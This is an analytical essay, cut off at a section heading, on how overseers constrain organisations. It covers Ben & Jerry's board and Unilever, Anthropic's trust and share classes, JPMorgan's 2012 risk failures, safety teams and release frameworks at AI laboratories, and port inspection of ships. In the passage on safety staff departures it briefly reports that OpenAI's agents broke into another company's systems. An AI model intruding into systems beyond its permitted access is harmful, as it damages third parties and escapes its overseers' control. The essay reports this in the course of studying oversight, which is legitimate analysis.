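For about two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the plant open. Keeping it open cost Unilever more than the ice-cream flavours the company used to support progressive causes. The independent directors still considered suing Unilever at times for breaking the agreement, so the lack of public conflict was not good evidence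 that the arrangement worked well.

### How the Israeli licence left the board's reach

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in that territory. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan to end them, and in October an amendment removed the territory from Zinger's licence. He kept selling there anyway. Israeli law bars companies from discriminating between customers by location, so he apparently had little choice if he wanted to stay in business in the rest of the country.

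On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence, which expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had that sentence included over the board's objections, and the board gave NBC its own statement.

Supporters of Israel organised boycotts of both companies, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Fortune (2026) put the sales by state pension funds at almost $1 billion. An activist investor intervened, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. It's hard to say how much of this the licence caused. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after it failed to buy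 GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion. A pension fund that sells its shares to another investor also takes no money out of the company.

In 2022, before Zinger's licence ran out, Unilever gave him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory permanently. He no longer had to renew the licence, which had required Ben & Jerry's consent each time. Unilever left the board and all its seats in place but moved the disputed business to an owner the board had no power over.

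The relocation was only on paper, since the same man went on selling the same product in the same places. Unilever lost little by the move, since it gave up one small foreign business and could hope to end the boycotts, so L in the inequality was low. Reach was close to zero, because the board's veto applied to what Ben & Jerry's chief executive did with the trademark, and Zinger no longer depended on him. Under those conditions, an order that Unilever considered so damaging could hardly bind it.

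The merger agreement was supposed to prevent Unilever from bypassing the board this way. The directors sued in July 2022, relying on Unilever's promise not to obstruct them. The agreement also stated that a breach would cause "irreparable damages", which a court normally has to find before it grants an emergency order. That clause did not bind the court, which refused in August to block the transfer, partly because Zinger would use only the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The two sides settled in December.

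The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by silencing the company on Gaza. Unilever answered that Mittal had become "recklessly" focused on the conflict. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Unilever was also threatening to stop funding a charity the board cared about, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which received about $5 million a year from the company.

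Later in 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The board went with them, so its decisions could still hurt the new parent but no longer Unilever. In December Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for directors and ousted Mittal, who had said she would not resign. By May 2026 most of the independent directors had left, and one of the three legal proceedings between them and Unilever was still running. The 2000 terms had made these directors almost impossible to remove, and that protection lasted through about four years of open conflict.

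### The case for a removal clause

Fried and Reiter call directors of this kind "self-appointed mission guardians". The usual worry is that guardians do too little, because founders, investors and employees paid in shares all press for profit. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and no company can write a bonus scheme for benefiting society, so little corrects a guardian with poor judgement. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors hurt the owner and made permanent the sales they had wanted to end. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and count OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman as the other example. In their summary of the paper, they conclude that future companies with guardians will probably let a large majority of investors dismiss those guardians, as they say Anthropic did.

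Fried and Reiter's evidence for this comes from only two companies with fully protected guardians, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. They sensibly leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundations have purposes that seldom conflict with profit. But the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked for twenty years, and OpenAI fits the argument less well than they suggest. WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not prompted Sam Altman's dismissal. If that is right, OpenAI is a poor example of guardians pursuing their mission too hard.

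Fried also disclosed that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. The paper does not name the dispute or the side that called him. His involvement matters most for the claim that the Israeli decision fell outside the board's powers. The merger terms tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", and the company's articles called that mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that ending the licence was neither historical nor nonpartisan. That is a reasonable reading, though the directors disputed it.

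If Fried and Reiter are right on that point, the trouble came from a vague mandate, which weakens their case for a removal clause. An arbitrator who could rule within weeks on whether a decision fell within the board's powers would have solved the problem without making the directors easier to remove.

If a removal clause had let Unilever dismiss the directors in July 2021, Unilever would have dismissed them and renewed the licence. Or the directors would have foreseen this and kept quiet, and Unilever would still have renewed it. Either way, Unilever's investors would have been better off, but the mission would have gained much less. The ice cream would still have been on sale in the disputed territory, though under a licence that a later board might have ended. A board that kept quiet would also have survived to win smaller disputes like the one over Waterbury, a real but modest benefit.

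So the clause is prudent mainly from the investors' point of view. Fried and Reiter more or less accept this. They say the clause makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's stronger protection is good or bad for society. They also point out that when a company with guardians gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, companies without guardians will rush to take it. A removal clause does nothing to prevent this replication.

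The guardians' independence depends on how large a majority the clause requires and who can supply it. If 51 per cent of investors can dismiss them, the guardians are no more independent than ordinary directors, while a clause that requires 99 per cent will almost never be used. A threshold between the two limits how much the guardians' decisions can hurt investors before enough of them combine to dismiss the guardians.

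### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic's overseers are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes them as experts who would gain, over time, the power to elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as Ben & Jerry's directors did.

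Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes how the trust fits into the listed company. In November the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising some $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It now has five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg (2026) explains most of them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

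| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
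| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class T lets the trust pick most of the directors, and Class F gives the founders control of nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Unless most of the founders agree on how to use their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Buyers of Class A shares will generally not affect any result.

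The board has seven seats and the trust chooses four of the directors, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported shortly before the filing. On the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four had resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and under the rules at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore had no majority for about five months, though it could have restored one by filling the seat.

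Bilanz also describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which it can do only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The certificate of incorporation in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected could then press their directors to block the step, or replace those directors. The directors have their own legal duties, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must also weigh investors' interests.

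The trustees also need to know enough to object. Four of the five seats are filled. Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E is probably low on technical questions, and the trustees must rely on what directors and staff tell them. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official.

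### Who can overrule the trust

Reports often put the majority needed to overrule the trust at 85 per cent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Another post on the blog, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted the required majorities from the company's 2024 certificate, which set out two routes. One required 85 per cent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own share. The other required votes from the founders, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock. The post left open whether this was the removal process Anthropic had described in public or whether that process was in the separate trust agreement.

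Anthropic has since replaced the 2024 certificate. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Fried and Reiter wrote in May that a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors, but added that the full details were not public. The 85 per cent figure comes from the 2024 certificate and should not be quoted as the current threshold.

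The listing added the employees' shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these shares would serve as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's guide to the prospectus says that they vote on "specified protections". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, lists among his main findings that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The three accounts are consistent, and his is the most direct. His list does not give the size of the employee majority required, and the arrangement could be weak or strong depending on that number.

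Fried and Reiter were writing about a clause for investors, but since the listing, outside investors cannot win a general vote without the founders. If the old 85 per cent rule applied to today's general votes, removing the trust would take the founders' 50.1 per cent plus another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. The founders could block any removal, and would supply more than half of the votes if one passed. Unless the trust agreement gives investors a separate route, the people best placed to remove the trust now include the executives it is supposed to oversee. The power to remove it might spare investors a repeat of the Ben & Jerry's affair, but only when the founders agree with them.

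Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose no matter who held the Class T stock, according to Reuters' report on the filing, published by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?* But if the trust lost that stock, no independent body would choose the people who interpret that purpose. Anthropic is also not a charity, so it has no counterpart to the two attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI.

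The founders' share ends once the number of founders in their jointly owned company has stayed below three of the original seven for 90 days. If founders who quit Anthropic must also leave that company, as Mowshowitz's account suggests, a walkout by five of them would eventually end the founders' voting majority. Altman had no comparable majority to lose in 2023, and a 90-day limit would hardly have affected him anyway, because his dispute with the board lasted less than a week. When the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, which slows a hostile takeover.

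The trustees also face pressure that doesn't come from votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although its Class N shares carry no votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the trust's directors ordered a long halt to the main product, revenue would fall, but Anthropic would presumably still owe most of that money. C would be very large, and the founders, employees and outside investors would have a financial reason to resist.

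### A vote instead of a walkout

OpenAI's staff had no vote on Altman's dismissal, so they threatened to leave. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders objected. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could overrule the trust without anyone needing a job offer from a competitor. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed the letter in 2023, so a vote would probably have gone Altman's way under almost any threshold, with the same result as a walkout.

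If the staff were more divided, a vote could turn out differently from a walkout, because nobody would have to sign a letter, as Sutskever did, just to keep the company from collapsing. Employees could support a dismissed chief executive without pretending they would leave, or oppose him without seeing their colleagues leave. A vote therefore shows more clearly what the staff want, though their shareholdings will still influence how they vote.

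Employees' votes can also protect the trust. If the founders need those votes to overrule it, employees who side with the trustees can stop them. Employees worried about safety at OpenAI had no such power and could only argue or leave. How much protection the votes give depends on the threshold, which is unknown, and on whether employees would vote against the people who run the company. This is untested, so any estimate is a guess.

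On most questions, the staff's only leverage will still be the threat to leave. Class E covers only a few matters, which are unlikely to include a decision to delay a model. If the founders and the trust agree on an unpopular order, employees cannot outvote them, but they can resign together and, under California law, join a competitor.

No conflict between the trust and Anthropic's founders or investors had become public by early December 2026. On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker asked who would actually be able to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. The trustees may have had no reason to object, may have won arguments in private, or may have avoided starting any. Ben & Jerry's board also appeared free of conflict to outsiders until 2021.

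## Risk and safety teams inside the firm: JPMorgan and the AI laboratories

Boards meet a few times a year and rely on others to tell them what the firm is doing. Employees such as risk managers in a bank or safety researchers in an AI laboratory do the daily checking. A trading desk or product group that dislikes their judgement can bypass them without leaving the firm. For such a unit, L in the inequality is whatever it loses by disregarding its checkers, and r is the chance that somebody higher up then imposes the same limit.

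### A trading office and its limits

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a downturn. In the first three months of 2012, the traders tripled the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

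The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office had risk managers and several kinds of risk limit, but it breached those limits more than 330 times between January and April 2012. That count probably includes some long-running breaches many times. But the office eventually exceeded its limit on one measure, the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in credit prices, by more than 1,000 per cent. Risk staff recorded the breaches and notified more senior managers, but the traders kept buying.

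Senior executives watched the limit on value at risk most closely. Value at risk is an estimate of the most that a unit should lose on 95 days out of 100. In mid-January the office's figure pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase after hearing that a better model was coming. The new model took effect at the end of January and cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. This put the office back under its limit, with room to buy more.

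A task force of JPMorgan's managers examined the model afterwards and reported in January 2013. The analyst who built it worked for the trading side and had never built such a model before. Running it meant copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided the change in a price by the sum of the old and new values, when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. If a price rose from 4 to 6, for example, the formula should have given 40 per cent (2 divided by the average, 5) but would have given 20 per cent (2 divided by the sum, 10). The task force thought this mistake probably halved the volatility the model measured. In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it withdrew the model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

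In late February, one internal measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. The office's senior risk manager thought the numbers looked like "garbage".

He may have believed that sincerely, since the estimate had jumped within weeks. But he had spent years answering to Ina Drew, the head of the office, with only a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief risk officer. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012. Its risk committee met three times in 2011, and all its regular members worked in the office. Anyone there who wanted to challenge the traders had to persuade the traders' own boss. Drew ordered them to stop trading in late March, but by then the portfolio was too large to sell without heavy losses.

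The office kept its risk team throughout and followed most of the procedures. When a limit got in the way, somebody raised the limit, disputed it or replaced the model behind it, and each step looked like ordinary risk management. The office therefore lost almost nothing immediately by disregarding a warning (L), and there was little chance that anyone outside would enforce the limit if the office did not (r).

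### The regulator's repair

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, had informally pressed large banks to manage risk better since 2010. In 2014 it turned these expectations into written standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards (OCC, 2023) divide a bank into front-line units that earn money or support those that do, an independent risk unit, and internal audit. No front-line executive may oversee the risk unit. Its head ranks one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee must approve the head's appointment, removal and pay.

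The risk unit should also tell the board about any significant case in which its assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's, or in which the chief executive fails to hold front-line units to the rules. At JPMorgan in 2012, a disagreement could end inside the office where it began. Under the standards, such a disagreement should reach people who don't depend on the trading profits, which raises r. The standards also cover how and when a bank tells the OCC that it has breached a limit.

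These protections work only if the risk chief recognises the danger. A well-protected officer who also thought the $6.3 billion estimate was garbage would have had nothing to report. The directors must also be willing to act on a technical dispute they may only half understand.

The evidence that independent risk officers reduce losses is encouraging but not settled. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk function, using measures such as whether the risk chief is a senior executive and how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, smaller extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores in one year also tended to have smaller extreme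 losses in the next.

Cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong risk officers, and statistical controls can't fully rule that out. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) also offers contrary evidence. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and their holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. The study suggests that the new officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which the derivatives seemed to offer, and that other executives may have felt free to worry less once they had appointed an expert. Kim Pernell, the lead author, told the University of Toronto that the appointments had led to more of the behaviour that contributed to the 2008 crash.

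The two studies can be reconciled, because one measures how much power the risk function had and the other measures only whether a bank had created the post. A risk chief without power could plausibly make a bank less careful by reassuring everyone that somebody else was watching. JPMorgan's office fits that explanation, though it is only one case. Both studies use data from before the 2014 standards, so neither tests them.

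In December 2025 OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for applying the standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, arguing that the standards were extremely prescriptive and that only the largest banks posed enough danger to justify the burden. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) reports that the change is expected to reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. JPMorgan would remain covered. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with unusually complex operations, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. By the end of November, OCC (2026) had not listed the change among the final rules for 2026.

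Sanneh (2026) reported in August, in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, that the two regulators had adopted rules directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners might now pay less attention to a weak reporting line that has not yet led to losses, depending on how they read "material". The Chief Investment Office's reporting lines would have fit that description in 2011.

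NASA's inspectors had a similar weakness, but it came from their budgets rather than bonuses. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The investigating board found that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The board called for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

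### A safety board for two companies

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to approve the release of powerful models by either. On paper, the board had authority that OpenAI's own directors lacked over Microsoft, which held a licence to the technology.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had included an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, and that the joint board had not approved it. Microsoft at first denied using the model, but later acknowledged that small tests had mixed in results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

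No public evidence shows that the test harmed anybody, but Microsoft could run it without the board because it had the model, the computers and the users. The board could refuse a request, but it had no way of its own to learn of a test that nobody had submitted. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, not from Sam Altman, the chief executive. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. In both episodes the problem was a lack of information, the E in Aghion and Tirole's model.

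### Superalignment and its promised computers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

The last three words limited the promise to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20 over four years. If the company's total later grew to 500, OpenAI would still have kept its word by giving the team those 20 units, or 4 per cent of the new total. The pledge also left open who would decide when the team got its share. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent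 and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) calls the departures the "superalignment defection". The word "defection" suggests that the staff took away something the company needed, but OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, in the same week they left.

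Superalignment was a research team with no authority to stop a release, and it depended on the company for what it needed most, computing power. A safety group that must ask the product side for computers every month has roughly the standing of an inspector paid by the programme under inspection, a problem the Columbia investigators would have recognised. A fixed allocation that managers could not redirect would have helped, but it would have been expensive, because the company can't use that computing power to train or sell a model.

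### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

For decisions about particular models, OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023 and last revised in April 2025. The current version tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Staff test whether a model has reached a "high" or "critical" level in any of these. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, which judges the level of risk and recommends safeguards.

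The group only makes recommendations. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can overrule him, but only if it knows about the decision. Under the framework's first version, the company's leadership also appointed the advisory group's members and chair. By contrast, a bank can remove its risk chief only with the board's approval, and the risk chief should tell the board about serious disagreements with the chief executive, even if the chief executive objects.

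Giving one accountable executive the final say makes decisions quicker and prevents anyone from shifting responsibility to a committee. Safety researchers can also be wrong about a risk, and a group with a veto might use it too freely because it doesn't bear the consequences of a delay. The banking standards meet these objections fairly well because they leave the decision with management and protect only the process for raising disagreements to higher levels. Fan and Nguyen propose that the law should require AI companies to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI already has one on its nonprofit's board, so it more urgently needs protected staff who report to that committee.

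The framework has had some effect. When OpenAI's model Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks in 2026, the company paused some of its training and testing, according to Not For Private Gain. But the framework contained no specific safeguards for critical models. OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level, then designated Astra critical without having done so. It announced on 18 August that it would update the framework, and restarted its largest training run ten days later. In November it announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had to work out safeguards for its most dangerous model while a product was waiting on that model, when a safety team's bargaining position is about at its weakest.

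OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. This is a sensible response in principle to competitors replicating a dangerous capability, but it lets the least careful competitor weaken the advisory group's position even if the group's own judgment hasn't changed.

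### Other laboratories and recent departures

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring both people's approval made it harder to get, but Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Under the banking standards, someone who helps run the work under review could not also lead the review. However, Kaplan already had a standing in the company that a compliance officer from outside would take years to acquire.

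Anthropic has revised the policy since then. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that the prospectus for the company's listing also left unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule that the company must defer to the board.

Google DeepMind splits safety oversight between two internal councils. In April 2025 the company said that its chief operating officer co-chaired one and that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the other, which deals with the most powerful future systems. Senior people therefore hear about safety problems early, but they are also responsible for getting the work done, so neither council is very independent of it.

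Safety staff have continued to leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the company's agents broke into another company's systems, according to Not For Private Gain. It also notes significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff. People in this industry change jobs often and for many reasons, so departures alone are weak evidence that managers are ignoring safety advice. Resignation letters are better evidence, but they give only the writer's side and tend to be vague about particular decisions.

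### What a resignation can achieve

OpenAI's engineers forced their board to back down in 2023 by threatening to leave. Its safety researchers could make the same threat, and many had good offers from competitors, but their leaving would not have stopped the company from releasing models. A product group can usually proceed without the safety team, which can't stop a release unless somebody in charge agrees.

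In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, a safety team's threat to leave fails because the company would lose more by giving way than by losing the team. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay the team wants would cost the company 50, while the team's departure would cost it 5 in lost skill and bad publicity. The company will let the team leave. By contrast, when almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the company stood to lose its entire value.

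Resignations also weaken the safety team. As on Nigeria's railways, the people most willing to object are probably the first to leave. The remaining team is smaller and may be less inclined to argue.

A researcher who leaves can still tell the public what happened, and this may be a safety team's strongest source of influence. Leike published his criticism on 17 May 2024. Eleven days later OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. The company may already have been planning the committee, but the timing suggests that public criticism at least sped it up.

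For years OpenAI had limited by contract what former employees could say about it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares. Anthropic's 2024 policy ruled out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

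The inequality concerns the cost of leaving for the overseen. The agreements had raised the cost for an overseer of leaving and speaking out, so a researcher who had lost an argument inside the company had good reason to keep quiet about it afterwards.

### Protection for those who stay

Whistleblower law should allow a worried employee to speak without resigning first. California already protected workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but an AI company can take a grave risk without breaking any law. Current and former employees of AI companies made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

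SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, partly fills that gap. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

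The company may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If it loses, it may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any who are accused. This is the nearest thing AI safety staff have to a bank risk chief's line to the board, and it should raise E for the directors. But a company could train and release a model between one quarterly update to the directors and the next.

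The protection also doesn't cover statements to journalists, and it may not cover an engineer on a product team who notices a danger. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could use it only if a protected report had contributed to their dismissal. A report also doesn't stop a release by itself. The attorney general needs a legal basis to intervene, and many risky releases will not provide one.

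Some of OpenAI's promises may fall outside SB 53. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to its existing Preparedness Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Breaking the new framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the Preparedness Framework in several respects. The new framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, and largely omits models used only inside the company. An employee who saw OpenAI break a promise found only in the older framework might therefore have no violation of SB 53 to report. To be protected under that law, the employee would have to show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

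## Ships that change flag and inspection in port

The overseers described so far sit inside a firm or directly above it. Ships are overseen from outside, by a state that the shipowner can choose. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, known as its "flag state", according to the British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026). The flag state applies safety and labour rules to the ship and is responsible for its certificates. On the high seas it is, with few exceptions, the only state that may enforce any law on board. An owner who finds the flag state's rules burdensome can register the ship elsewhere without changing its route or cargo. Since the 1980s, the countries where ships load and unload have responded by jointly organising inspections of foreign ships.

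### Choosing a flag

Ships spend much of their working lives outside any country's territory, so international law gives each one a nationality to make some state answerable for it. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define one. Many countries therefore register ships whose owners have no other connection with them. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* describes these open registers as having loose nationality requirements and attracting owners with competitive advantages. These include low taxes, the freedom to hire crews from anywhere and, in some registers, a relaxed attitude to safety. Critics call such flags "flags of convenience". An early case, unrelated to safety, came in 1922, when the owners of two American liners moved them to Panama's register, partly so that the ships could serve alcohol during Prohibition.

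According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners had the largest fleets by carrying capacity at the start of 2026, but the largest registers were those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest open registers hold 55 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. Liberia alone has 18.1 per cent, with about 5,400 ships, while only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

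An open register can still be careful. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, grades flag states on 19 criteria. Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one potential negative mark. Shipowners have an interest in how the registers they use are rated, but port inspectors' records also show that the worst flags are mostly small.

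### From the Amoco Cadiz to the Paris Memorandum

In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering in heavy weather and broke up off Brittany, spilling more than 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. It belonged to an American oil company and flew Liberia's flag. France had to clean up the coast, although Liberia had been mainly responsible for checking the ship.

Eight North Sea states had signed a memorandum in The Hague that same month, mostly about working conditions at sea. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) trace port state control back to that agreement in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*. After the spill, European governments wanted a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) in January 1982. It now has 28 members, including Canada, though the others suspended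 Russia in May 2022.

The memorandum is an agreement among maritime authorities, which promise to inspect foreign ships by a common method and share the results. EU members are also legally required to do this under a directive that the EU last revised in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Port State control* (2024). The common method matters because ports compete for trade, and if Rotterdam were strict and Antwerp lenient, a substandard ship would go to Antwerp.

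An inspector who boards a ship first checks its certificates and general condition. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship in more detail and records each fault as a "deficiency", with a deadline for fixing it. When faults make the ship unsafe to sail, the authorities detain it in port until the owner fixes them. If the port has no suitable yard, the authorities may let the ship sail to a named yard elsewhere. The owner pays for the repairs and loses what the ship would have earned in the meantime.

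Some owners would still rather take the risk, so the members can also ban a ship from all their ports. A first ban normally lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), its annual report for 2025, lists 45 bans over three years. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to turn up at the agreed repair yard, and one for sailing in defiance of a detention.

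### Which ships the inspectors choose

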